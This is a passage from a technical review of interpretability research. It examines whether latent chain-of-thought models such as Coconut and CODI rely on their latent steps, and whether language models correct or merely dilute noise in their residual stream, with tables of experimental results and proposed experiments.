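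CODI on GSM8K is the more open case. In GPT-2 it scores 41.8 per cent with its latent steps and 25.6 per cent without them, a loss of 16.2 points. Suppose natural replacements cost the same, and that replacing both routes leaves no correct answers. The interaction is then

41.8 − 16.2 − (loss from replacing the question) = 25.6 − (loss from replacing the question)

If replacing only the question lowers the score by exactly 25.6 points, the simplest interpretation is that the model solves some problems directly from the question and others through its latent steps, with no overlap. A smaller drop would mean that it can solve some problems by either route, and a larger drop would mean that some problems require both.

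## Do harder tasks make latent steps necessary?

Without its latent steps, Coconut loses almost no accuracy on the logic puzzles in ProsQA but most of its accuracy on the arithmetic problems in GSM8K. Latent steps matter more in arithmetic, so their redundancy on ProsQA may come partly from the puzzles being too easy to need them, and not only from the model. But difficulty alone doesn't reliably predict whether a model needs latent steps, and latent reasoning can fail completely on tasks that are too hard.

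### Stopping after fewer steps

Dilgren and Wiegreffe used early stopping to test how many of the six latent steps Coconut and CODI models need. For the models that reason in words, they removed whole written steps. The table shows the stable match, the point after which the answer no longer changes, as an average percentage of the available steps.

| Base model and task | Written reasoning | Coconut | CODI |
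|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, PrOntoQA | 47.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| GPT-2, ProsQA | 97.7 | 0.0 | 4.0 |
| GPT-2, GSM8K | 99.3 | 69.0 | 53.6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, PrOntoQA | 54.7 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, ProsQA | 74.7 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, GSM8K | 90.6 | 22.5 | 37.7 |

The latent models almost never need any of their latent steps on the two logic tasks, where written reasoning needs 47 to 98 per cent of its steps. On GSM8K, Coconut needs about four of its six steps in GPT-2 but little more than one in Llama. The share of steps needed varies widely between GSM8K questions, with standard deviations above 30 percentage points, so some questions need hardly any latent steps and others need nearly all of them.

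For Coconut in GPT-2 on GSM8K, the model's answer first matches its final answer after 54 per cent of the steps, but the match becomes stable only after 69 per cent. So on some questions the model reaches its final answer, drops it and returns to it.

The high figures for written reasoning on ProsQA may be partly an artefact. If an interrupted model guessed between the two categories, it would match its final answer about half the time with no steps, and the average first match could not exceed roughly 50 per cent, but in GPT-2 it is 92 per cent. The interrupted model probably often names neither category, perhaps because it continues the chain from where the text stops. This test therefore exaggerates the contrast with latent reasoning, although the contrast is real.

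PrOntoQA may also be easier than it looks. Dilgren and Wiegreffe noticed that always choosing the category with the most branches solves every question in the dataset. In one question, for example, Max is both a vumpus and a lorpus, and the model has to decide whether he is not wooden. Being a vumpus implies two further facts, being a lorpus implies only one, and the vumpus branch leads to the answer. A model could choose the right branch by counting how often each category appears, without any logic. Dilgren and Wiegreffe did not test whether the models use this shortcut.

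### One model with three ways of answering

Latent models see written reasoning during training, whereas the usual baseline sees only questions and answers. To remove this difference, Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained single models to answer directly, after latent steps or after written reasoning. The training loss adds up the three tasks:

loss = loss(latent) + loss(written) + loss(direct)

CODI models also keep their distillation term. At test time, special tokens select the mode, so all three modes share the same weights and training data. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

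| Model | GSM8K, direct | GSM8K, latent | GSM8K, written | ProsQA, direct | ProsQA, latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut, GPT-2 | 22.4 | 22.1 | 41.3 | 94.2 | 94.2 |
| Coconut, Llama 3.2 1B | 29.2 | 30.1 | 59.4 | 99.8 | 99.8 |
| CODI, GPT-2 | 27.8 | 33.7 | 37.2 | 79.8 | 80.0 |
| CODI, Llama 3.2 1B | 36.1 | 33.7 | 53.6 | 96.8 | 96.4 |

On ProsQA, the latent steps change accuracy by at most 0.4 points, and the results on PrOntoQA are similar. Most of the apparent benefit of latent reasoning on these tasks therefore comes from training. The three-mode Coconut model based on GPT-2 does far better on ProsQA, even without reasoning steps, than a GPT-2 trained only on questions and answers.

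On GSM8K, only CODI in GPT-2 gains clearly from its latent steps, even though every model needed some steps in the early-stopping results. A model trained only for latent reasoning may need its steps because it never learned to answer without them, rather than because the task requires them.

The control has its own weakness, because training for three modes can damage the latent mode. CODI in Llama scores 56.0 per cent on GSM8K when trained normally but only 33.7 per cent as a three-mode model. The normal model is about 20 points better than the three-mode model's direct answers, so latent steps can probably contribute more than this control suggests. Training on direct answers may also strengthen the shortcut from question to answer, which the latent mode can then use.

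Dilgren and Wiegreffe took the design from Cywiński and colleagues, who had trained a three-mode CODI model based on Llama 3.2 1B on GSM8K and CommonsenseQA together. They also tested it on MultiArith and SVAMP, two sets of arithmetic word problems not in the training data.

| Task | Direct | Latent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 36.7% | 41.6% | +4.9 |
| MultiArith | 67.8% | 83.3% | +15.6 |
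| SVAMP | 45.8% | 48.5% | +2.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | 67.2% | 66.9% | −0.3 |

Dilgren and Wiegreffe used the same method and base model but measured a loss of 2.4 points on GSM8K instead of a gain of 4.9. The direct scores are nearly identical (36.1 and 36.7 per cent), so the difference comes from the latent mode, which seems sensitive to details of training. Both results are far below the 24.7-point gain that Shen and colleagues found by comparing separately trained models.

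Comparing MultiArith with CommonsenseQA is more informative because the two are about equally hard for the model, which answers about 67 per cent of each correctly when it answers directly. Latent steps help on MultiArith but not on CommonsenseQA. They also help more on MultiArith than on GSM8K, which is much harder. The benefit seems to depend on whether a problem has intermediate results that the model can calculate and store. Here one model was trained on both GSM8K and CommonsenseQA, so separate training can't explain the contrast between them.

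### What the arithmetic steps contain

Cywiński and colleagues then used 20 templates for three-step problems to study where the model stores intermediate results. In one, a team of 3 members recruits 5 more, and each member then recruits 2 others. The steps are 3 + 5 = 8, 8 × 2 = 16 and 8 + 16 = 24. The third latent vector usually contained the first result, 8, and the fifth contained the second result, 16.

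Patching showed that the model uses these values. Replacing the third or fifth vector with an average from other problems with the same intermediate result left accuracy unchanged, while using an average from problems with different intermediate results lowered it notably. Neither replacement affected accuracy for the other vectors, so they hold little that is specific to the problem. Replacing only the fifth vector also changed some answers to the value implied by the new intermediate result, far more often than inserting a random vector did. Most answers didn't change to that value, perhaps because the question still implied the original result.

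Averaging the states at the question's positions over 50 versions of each problem kept the problem's structure but blurred its numbers, and the model then almost never answered correctly. Restoring the original latent vectors raised accuracy to about 20 per cent, compared with 55 per cent for the undisturbed model. Vectors from other problems with the same intermediate results worked equally well, while vectors from problems with different results did not help.

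This comes close to the test of cutting both routes, and the latent vectors alone support about 20 of the 55 points. If removing the vectors while keeping the question clear lowered accuracy by fewer than 20 points, some problems would have two working routes. The researchers observed that the model partly computes both the intermediate results and the answer while reading the question, so some overlap between the routes is likely.

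Dilgren and Wiegreffe looked for complete solutions on a broader range of GSM8K problems. They converted each latent vector into its ten most likely words, then worked backwards from the answer to check whether the numbers needed for each step appeared at earlier positions. When they counted alternative solutions and allowed numbers from the question, they found a correct solution for 65 to 93 per cent of correct answers, depending on the model. Solutions chosen at random from other problems matched only 2 to 8 per cent of the time, even when the researchers took the best of five.

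The search found complete solutions less often on longer problems. Among correct answers by Coconut in GPT-2, the share with a complete solution fell from 99 per cent on two-step problems to 38 per cent on five-step ones. For CODI in GPT-2, it fell from 85 to 20 per cent. If harder problems simply made models use more of their latent steps, we might expect the share to rise. Some of the decline is unavoidable, because a longer solution has more numbers that the search can miss. The model can also combine two steps into one, which counts as a failure if the shorter solution isn't on the search's list.

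In a stricter test, they changed a number in the question and checked whether the latent vector changed to the matching new result. For Coconut in GPT-2, they verified every step in 67 per cent of correct answers when all three changes per step had to succeed, and in 93 per cent when one was enough. This shows that the vectors follow the calculation, but the answer may not depend on them, since DLR-SFT's ignored codes also contained correct intermediate steps.

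### Influence that skips steps

Li and colleagues (ICML 2026) zeroed one latent step at a time in models based on GPT-2, Llama 3 1B and Qwen3 4B. This changed roughly 10 to 20 per cent of GSM8K answers in several models, and sometimes more, but mostly fewer than 10 per cent of CommonsenseQA answers. The effect varied by step and was often largest in the middle steps. Zeroing a step generally changed more answers in Coconut models than in CODI models, and fewer when the base model was stronger.

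Early stopping showed a similar contrast. On CommonsenseQA, the models produced a correct answer within the first few steps for most of the questions they could solve, whereas on GSM8K, additional correct answers often kept appearing until the sixth step.

Answer format may explain some of the difference in flip rates. CommonsenseQA has only five options, but a GSM8K answer can be any number, and these small models get many questions wrong, so one wrong number can easily turn into another. Counting flips only among originally correct answers would make the two tasks easier to compare.

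Stronger models may have lower flip rates because the same questions are easier for them. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) found that difficulty had this kind of effect in written reasoning. When researchers altered a model's reasoning, the model still reached the right answer on tasks that were easy for it, but followed the altered reasoning to a wrong answer on hard ones. Within the MMLU exam, with the format held constant, the effect differed sevenfold between subjects. But written words are a much stronger input than latent vectors in most swap experiments, so the result may not carry over to latent steps.

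To trace how one step affects another, Li and colleagues zeroed step t and let the model answer right after a later step s. The influence W(t, s) is the KL divergence between its answer distributions with and without the zeroing. After scaling all influences to add up to 1, they calculated

locality = Σ W(t, t+1)

span = Σ (s − t) · W(t, s)

If each step influenced only the next one, locality and span would both be 1. If all 15 pairs among six steps had equal influence, locality would be 0.33 and span 2.33. Written reasoning had a locality of at least 0.6 on GSM8K in every model, so it behaved mostly like a chain. Latent reasoning was much less local, and many influences skipped intermediate steps. In Coconut, early steps often affected the last one directly.

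Such skips can make a useful step look dispensable. Suppose step 1 sends information to step 3 both directly and through step 2:

signal at step 3 = direct part + part through step 2 = 0.6 + 0.4

Zeroing step 2 removes 40 per cent of the signal, and the remaining 60 per cent may be enough to keep the answer the same. In a pure chain, the direct part would be 0, so zeroing step 2 would remove the whole signal. A step may also have little effect on the answer by itself but shape later states that together affect the answer.

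Skips don't always mean redundancy, though. In Carmen's puzzle, the time for the crosswords (30) isn't needed to calculate the time for the sudokus (40), so the first result has to skip ahead to the final sum. An influence will also skip over any step that does nothing. The measurement is probably also biased towards skips, because the model can attend directly to step t when it answers after step s. A large W(t, s) therefore doesn't prove that step t changed the state at step s.

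Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, found clearer evidence of redundancy by blocking several steps at once. They trained a three-layer CODI model on calculations with two successive updates, for which the model needs one intermediate result. Blocking the answer's attention to all six latent positions and the two markers around them reduced accuracy to 3.8 per cent. Leaving just one of the first four latent positions open restored most of the accuracy. Any of these four positions can apparently supply the intermediate result, so removing one of them would probably look harmless even though the model needs the group.

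### When longer problems are not deeper

Their task also allows a more controlled test of difficulty. The model receives a series of numbers x and starts with s(1) = x(1). It then updates

s(t) = s(t−1) · x(t) + 1 (mod 50)

where "mod 50" means the remainder after division by 50. For the numbers 7, 4 and 3, the first update gives 7 · 4 + 1 = 29, and the second gives 29 · 3 + 1 = 88, or 38 after taking the remainder.

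In problems with two or three updates, Liang and Pan could read every intermediate result in the latent steps. With four or more updates, they could reliably read only the last one or two results, even in problems with 31 updates. Longer problems did not produce longer chains of latent results. Csordás and colleagues similarly found that models did not use more layers for harder questions.

One reason is that the longer problems require fewer sequential steps than their length suggests. If the multiplier x(t) is 10, then previous results of 3, 8 and 13 all lead to 31, so later results are the same whichever of them it was. Of the 49 possible non-zero multipliers, 29 share a factor with 50 and lose information in this way. The answer therefore tends to depend mostly on the last few updates.

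When Liang and Pan changed the modulus to a prime number such as 41, multiplying by any non-zero number preserved information, so the whole history mattered. Accuracy fell sharply, and even the last intermediate result was no longer readable. They found the same pattern in a second task that let them directly control how many updates lose information. The harder version should have made latent steps more useful, but the model mostly failed to learn it.

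Giving the model more steps did not reliably lengthen the chain either. Liang and Pan varied the number of latent steps from 1 to 20 on problems with 31 updates, but they used a modulus of 50, which makes a long chain less useful. More steps might still help with a prime modulus, or in a model with more than a few layers.

*Ceiling of a Task* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that a model doesn't need a chain of reasoning for tasks it can compute in parallel. It also argues that no training method can compress serial reasoning, in which each step depends on the previous one, into a few latent steps. A fixed number of latent steps should therefore help most on problems that are too deep for one pass but shallow enough for a few. For GPT-2 with six latent steps, these are problems that need more than 12 layers but no more than 84. ProsQA needs only three to six reasoning steps, so a single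 pass may well be enough.

### A decisive task

ProsQA, CommonsenseQA and GSM8K, the tasks compared so far, differ in difficulty, but also in answer format, required knowledge and training set size. Nearly all the experiments use six latent steps, most train a separate model for each task, and the largest model has 4 billion parameters. Cui and colleagues' results suggest that the training signal also affects how much a model depends on its latent steps.

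A better test would use one kind of problem and vary only the number of dependent steps, n. Each step would have to preserve the information from the previous one, and there should be no way to do several steps at once. The prime version of Liang and Pan's task meets the first condition but not the second, because two updates with the multipliers a and b combine into one:

(s · a + 1) · b + 1 = s · ab + b + 1

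A model could finish 31 updates in five rounds by merging neighbouring updates in pairs. Evaluating a logic circuit, in which every gate depends on earlier gates, would be a better task, because computer scientists believe it has no general parallel shortcut. The output should have many possible values so that lucky guesses are rare.

A single model would train on circuits of many depths and with different numbers of latent steps, k. If one pass can handle c dependent steps, the model should succeed up to

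n = c · (k + 1)

For c = 3, the model could solve problems with up to 3 steps directly and up to 21 steps when it uses six latent steps. Researchers would need to confirm that the model fails beyond 3 steps when it answers directly, and that training it to answer directly does not weaken its latent mode. They could then delete or swap single latent steps at each depth.

If redundancy comes from easy tests, deleting one step should do little harm at n = 6, where five of the six steps are spare, but make almost every answer wrong at n = 21, where no steps are spare. If accuracy instead collapses beyond n = 9, even though deleting any single step does no harm at n = 9, the model would be duplicating work in steps it could have used to solve deeper problems. The redundancy would then come from the model rather than from easy tests.

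## Is noise corrected or merely diluted?

Noise in the residual stream often fades before it reaches the output, either because the growing stream dilutes it or because later layers write something that opposes it. Layers that correct noise might pull any unusual state back towards the states that ordinary text produces, or they might remove noise from each feature separately, as a model that computes in superposition would have to. These possibilities predict different results in four kinds of experiment.

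| Experiment | Dilution only | Pull towards ordinary states | Correction of each feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increase a disturbance step by step | Effect grows in proportion | Small effect, then a jump | Small effect, then a jump |
| Disturb an artificial state instead of a real one | Same robustness | Less robustness | Same robustness, if the state consists of real features |
| Displace a state and follow it through the layers | Displacement keeps its size | Displacement shrinks | Displacement shrinks, unless it switches features on or off |
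| Split a push between two feature directions | Same effect as a push along one | No clear prediction | Less effect |

### How MLP blocks create plateaus

Heimersheim and Mendel had found activation plateaus in the smallest GPT-2. Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), whose results *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* draws on, looked for the part of the model that creates them. They took pairs of texts that differed only in the last token and moved that token's state in GPT-2 Large in small steps from one text's value to the other's. At each later layer they measured

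d = ‖x − A‖ / (‖x − A‖ + ‖x − B‖)

where x is the state in the altered run, and A and B are the states that the two texts normally produce there. For some pairs, d rose steadily from 0 to 1. For others it stayed low, jumped and then stayed high. The flat parts became flatter and the jump sharper with every layer between the change and the measurement. All parts of the model contributed to this, the early layers somewhat more than the late ones.

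A mild effect in each layer is enough to produce a sharp boundary. Suppose a layer takes a state that lies a fraction t of the way from A to B and moves it to 3t² − 2t³. A state at 0.3 moves to 0.22 after one layer, 0.12 after two and 0.04 after three, while a state at 0.7 approaches B just as quickly.

Shinkle and Heimersheim then froze one type of block at a time by replacing its outputs with their average over all the steps between A and B. Freezing the attention blocks hardly changed the curves, but freezing the MLP blocks removed the plateaus completely. Frozen MLP blocks still add vectors to the stream, but these vectors no longer depend on the disturbance, which is close to what the dilution view describes. Since the plateaus disappear, growth of the stream can't explain them. The experiment doesn't show that the MLP blocks correct errors, though, because any sufficiently nonlinear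 response could bend the curve.

Normalisation could also contribute. The residual stream gets shorter near the boundary between two plateaus, so a step of the same size rotates it more there. But the plateaus looked almost identical in a version of GPT-2 Large without LayerNorm. That version began as the ordinary trained model and was fine-tuned after a linear operation replaced LayerNorm, so its MLP blocks may have kept a mechanism they learned alongside LayerNorm, or taken over part of its role. A model trained without LayerNorm from the start would be a better test of whether plateaus need it to form.

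### Artificial starting states

If a model applies a threshold to each feature, any sum of a few features at normal strengths should have a plateau, even if no text produces that combination. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, using features from a sparse autoencoder. They replaced each active feature in a real activation with another that is active about as often, keeping the strengths the same. In a more careful version, they also tried to preserve the angles between the strongest feature and the others.

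Giglemiani and colleagues pushed 1,000 activations of each kind towards random targets and measured how far each had to move before the state after the last layer changed by a fixed amount. Real activations had the flattest plateaus. The more careful artificial ones did about as well as random vectors with the same mean and covariance, and the simpler ones did worse. This is evidence against a separate threshold for every feature, but only if the autoencoder found the features that GPT-2 uses. They also report that the angles between features in their artificial activations didn't closely match those in real ones.

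They measured distance because KL divergence can suggest a plateau where none exists. KL divergence showed a flat region and then a jump even when they changed the state immediately before the output matrix, with no layers left to correct the change. Measured by distance, the effect grew linearly before the jump, with a slope that varied from case to case, so part of the disturbance still got through.

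Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, found a clearer difference in Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B. They made artificial activations by sampling from a normal distribution with the mean and covariance of real ones, or by shuffling each coordinate between real ones. Real activations usually grew slightly longer as they passed through the layers. The artificial ones got shorter at many layers. When a block adds f to the stream x, the new length is given by

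‖x + f‖² = ‖x‖² + 2x · f + ‖f‖²

Adding a block's output f to the residual stream x shortens the stream only if x · f is less than −‖f‖²/2, so f must point partly against x. A random output in thousands of dimensions would be nearly perpendicular to x and would lengthen the stream. The shortening is therefore evidence that the layers respond to the artificial state and do more than dilute it.

As the artificial states passed through more layers, their growth approached that of real states. Finlayson and colleagues interpret this as error correction that gradually moves the artificial states to more natural regions. Dilution may explain part of the change, because the artificial vector makes up less of the residual stream as layers add their own output. Normal growth also doesn't mean that the model has recovered information, since an artificial state has no original to return to.

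Finlayson and colleagues also moved a state around a circle through two activations and recorded how fast the output changed with the angle. Between two real activations, this rate rose to a peak, which they call a velocity barrier. Artificial pairs generally had no such barrier, even though each artificial activation lay in a region of low sensitivity. Barrier height distinguished real from artificial pairs with an AUROC of 0.938 to 0.996, depending on the model. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen real pair scores higher than a randomly chosen artificial one, so 0.5 would be chance.

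Dilution alone can't produce this difference. However, in some experiments, Finlayson and colleagues removed all the preceding text except the start token to isolate the MLP blocks. Their results for length were similar when they left the text in.

### Displaced states

An artificial activation has no correct value, so it can't show whether a disturbed state returns to where it would have been. *Transformer Dynamics* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2025) tested this more directly, using the idea of attractors from neuroscience, which are patterns that brain activity returns to after a disturbance.

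They recorded the residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B before every attention and MLP block, which gives 64 states for its 32 layers. They reduced these states to points on a plane using principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which data vary most. For one prompt, "I'm sorry, Dave. I'm afraid I can't do that.", they replaced the state at a chosen layer with one from a grid of typically 100 points on this plane and followed each replacement through the next 12 blocks.

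States displaced at the first layer or layer 7 moved back towards their starting region. States displaced at later layers also moved in a regular pattern, but not towards their original positions. Dilution alone would have left the distances between the displaced states unchanged, so the early layers seem to do more than dilute the noise.

The return covers only a small part of the state, though. Each point on the plane fixes two numbers, and Fernando and Guitchounts filled in the rest of the 4,096 dimensions from the average over all states. This removed almost everything specific to the prompt, and movement on the plane can't show whether any of it came back. They call the result preliminary.

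It also seems to conflict with the finding that small Gaussian noise grew relative to the stream when researchers injected it into early layers of Llama 2 7B. But Gaussian noise goes in all directions, whereas Fernando and Guitchounts moved the state along the two directions in which it naturally varies most. Early layers could correct large displacements along these two directions and still amplify small noise in others. Researchers could test this by displacing the same model's state by equal amounts along both kinds of direction.

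### The problem with sensitive directions

These experiments bear on whether models correct unusual states in general. If models correct individual features, a push along a feature direction should also leave the plateau sooner than other pushes of the same size. Heimersheim and Mendel had no list of GPT-2's features, so they instead pushed one real activation towards another, because the difference between the two should consist of a limited number of features. The output did change sooner than when they pushed towards a random vector with the same mean and covariance.

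In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim found a flaw in this comparison. To move from x towards a target y, one adds a multiple of

y − x

which also removes part of x. The model may react to the loss of its original features, whatever the new ones are. Lee and Heimersheim therefore pushed along y₁ − y₂, the difference between two activations other than x. They tested about 2 million tokens at layer 6 of the smallest GPT-2, with pushes of up to 101 units, where two real activations are on average 82 units apart.

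Pushes that removed part of x changed the output more, for both real and random targets. Without this removal, real and random activations gave almost the same result, so differences between real activations are not especially sensitive directions in themselves. The removal can't fully explain the original gap, though, because both of Heimersheim and Mendel's directions included it. Heimersheim has since added a note to the original report saying that he is less confident in the result and that baseline effects may largely explain it.

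Giglemiani and colleagues used the same kind of push towards a target in a separate experiment. The steepest change came after about 21 units towards a real activation, 22 towards an artificial one that preserved the angles between features, and 26 towards a random one. Because the targets were at different distances, Giglemiani and colleagues also measured the fraction of the way at which the change came. This was 52 per cent for real targets, 56 per cent for artificial targets that preserved the angles, 55 per cent for targets made from randomly chosen features, and 65 per cent for random targets. Preserving the angles therefore made no clear difference after adjusting for distance, although the results in units had seemed to show that it did.

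### Splitting a push between two features

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim designed a test that doesn't depend on comparing feature directions with random ones. It compares a push along one feature direction with a push split between two. They rotate an activation x by an angle α towards a unit vector u at right angles to it:

x(α) = cos α · x + sin α · ‖x‖ · u

At a given angle, every direction removes the same part of x, which avoids the flaw in the earlier experiment. The plateau-breaking angle is the smallest α at which the change in the second-to-last layer exceeds a threshold. For two directions u₁ and u₂ at right angles to each other, the mixture is

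u = cos φ · u₁ + sin φ · u₂

so φ = 45° splits the push evenly. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim assume that the response to a disturbance v has the form

response = F( Σ w(i) · |f(i) · v|^p )

where the f(i) are special directions, the weights w(i) say how sensitive the model is to each, and F is some function. If two directions have the same weight and the push has length 1, the sum is w · (cosᵖ φ + sinᵖ φ). For p = 2, cos² φ + sin² φ is always 1, so a mixture has exactly the same effect as either direction alone. For p = 4, an even mixture gives 1/4 + 1/4, which is only half as much.

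The argument extends to any number of directions. For p = 2, the sum equals

vᵀAv, with A = Σ w(i) · f(i) f(i)ᵀ

Here A is a d × d matrix, so it has at most d independent axes of sensitivity, while superposition requires many more features than dimensions. If the model is equally sensitive along all d axes, only the length of v matters. If it is more sensitive along some axes, mixtures of those axes will have more effect than the least sensitive features. In either case, the model cannot be more sensitive to features as a class than to their mixtures. Passive dilution leads to the same form, with p = 2, because if the later layers multiply v by a matrix J, the squared effect is ‖Jv‖² = vᵀJᵀJv.

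Real directions differ in sensitivity, so Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim scale each by its own plateau-breaking angle, α₁ or α₂. The mixtures should then satisfy

(sin α · cos φ / sin α₁)ᵖ + (sin α · sin φ / sin α₂)ᵖ = 1

This curve is a superellipse, which is a circle when p = 2 and approaches a square as p increases. In the limit, each direction has its own threshold, and moving along one direction does not help to reach the other's threshold.

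They tested three kinds of candidate feature in Gemma 2 9B. The first kind, contrastive directions, comes from matched texts that differ in one concept, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". The second comes from MELBO, which searches for directions with the largest effect on later layers, and the third comes from a sparse autoencoder. As the strictest control, they averaged the differences between randomly paired activations. The last column of the table shows how much extra push an even mixture of two equally sensitive directions needs, calculated from the median p.

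| Directions | Mean p (95% interval) | Median p | Extra push for a mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 (2.29–2.62) | 2.30 | 4.6% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 2.28 (2.14–2.47) | 2.19 | 3.1% |
| MELBO | 2.21 (2.01–2.42) | 2.16 | 2.6% |
| Random differences | 2.05 (2.00–2.10) | 2.02 | 0.3% |
| Random | 2.03 (2.00–2.07) | 2.02 | 0.3% |
| PCA | 2.03 (1.94–2.12) | 1.97 | −0.5% |

The conversion follows from setting φ = 45° and α₁ = α₂, which gives

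sin α / sin α₁ = 2^(1/2 − 1/p)

For p = 2.3 this ratio is 1.046. If a single direction breaks the plateau at 30 degrees, the mixture breaks it at 31.5. With fully independent thresholds, the ratio would be √2, an increase of 41 per cent. The measured increase is statistically significant but only about a ninth as large. By comparison, single directions differed in sensitivity, measured by KL divergence, by a factor of up to about 70.

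The contrastive result also held in five other models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters, and for different layers, thresholds and text sources, with median p between 2.11 and 2.50. The published comparison with random and PCA directions covers only Gemma. Rotating the contrastive directions away from their original orientations steadily lowered p to 2, so the effect depends on where they point.

The measured effect may be too small because the candidate feature directions are imperfect. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim applied their test to a small noise-removing network with known features and found p between 3 and 3.4. When they used directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to the true features, p fell to between 2.3 and 2.6, the range they see in language models. But this network has random weights with only two tuned scale factors, and nobody knows how closely contrastive directions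 match a language model's real features.

There is also a way for an ordinary p = 2 response to look like p = 2.3. The fit assumes that the effects of the two directions don't interact. Suppose they partly cancel in later layers, so that the boundary is

a² + b² + 2c · ab = 1

where a and b are the two scaled terms from the superellipse equation and c measures the interaction. With c = −0.09, an even mixture needs about 5 per cent extra push, the same as for p = 2.3. The mixtures in the experiment ran only from u₁ to u₂. Repeating the test from u₁ to −u₂ would separate the explanations, because cancellation would turn into reinforcement, whereas a true superellipse would bulge in both cases. Over many pairs with arbitrary signs, such interactions should mostly average out, and the controls suggest that they do. However, 19 of the 33 contrastive directions contrast English text with another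 language or with computer code, so their signs are not arbitrary.

### Superposition or sharp choices between words

Plateaus and a p above 2 could also come from the task language models learn. Predicting the next word is a form of classification, and training rewards a model for giving the right word a high probability. States halfway between two contexts rarely occur, so the model can switch abruptly between predictions there with little increase in loss. A network would benefit from switching abruptly even if it had fewer features than dimensions and therefore no interference to correct.

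The stable regions in OLMo and Qwen2 models fit this explanation, since they appear during training and separate prompts with different continuations. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* also reports that the logit difference between the two prompts' top words jumps much as the internal state does. Finlayson and colleagues found regions that correspond to large differences in behaviour. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, activations from refusals and from compliant answers lay in different basins, and moving the state at one token into the refusal basin could make the model refuse a harmless request. English occupied a much larger region than Chinese or Greek. Each basin could contain many smaller plateaus for single features, but the boundaries between basins seem to mark choices between outputs.

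A choice between words can even produce the bulging curve. Suppose pushing along u₁ makes one new word more likely and pushing along u₂ makes another more likely. The prediction changes when either word overtakes the current one. An equal mixture gives each word only 71 per cent of the push, so the push must be 41 per cent larger to reach the boundary. The boundary is then the square with p = ∞, which requires two rival words but no superposition. A p above 2 therefore indicates that the model responds nonlinearly to certain directions, but not why.

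The experiment also does not show that special directions outnumber dimensions, which is the condition that would make superposition need p above 2. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested a few dozen directions of each kind in models with thousands of dimensions. They also report that, in preliminary work, searching for the directions with the highest p found some that don't otherwise behave like features. Finding thousands of directions with high p would therefore not settle the question unless those directions also had identifiable functions.

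Training small models would be the cleanest way to separate the explanations, because researchers can choose both the number of features and the type of output. One model would have more features than dimensions but produce a continuous number, such as a weighted sum of many yes-or-no combinations. It should have plateaus if superposition causes them, but not if sharp choices do. The other model would have fewer features than dimensions and choose between words, so it should have plateaus if sharp choices cause them, but not if superposition does.

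To distinguish correction from dilution in a large language model, researchers could add weak noise to many inactive features at once, without favouring any other word, and read each feature before and after the next MLP blocks. If the model corrects each feature, the weak readings should shrink while the readings of active features stay near their normal values. If both shrink by the same proportion relative to the stream, dilution is the better explanation. If the whole state moves towards that of another common context, and active features change along with inactive ones, the model is pulling states towards familiar regions without correcting features one by one. This test needs a reliable list of the model's features, which sparse autoencoders may not yet provide.
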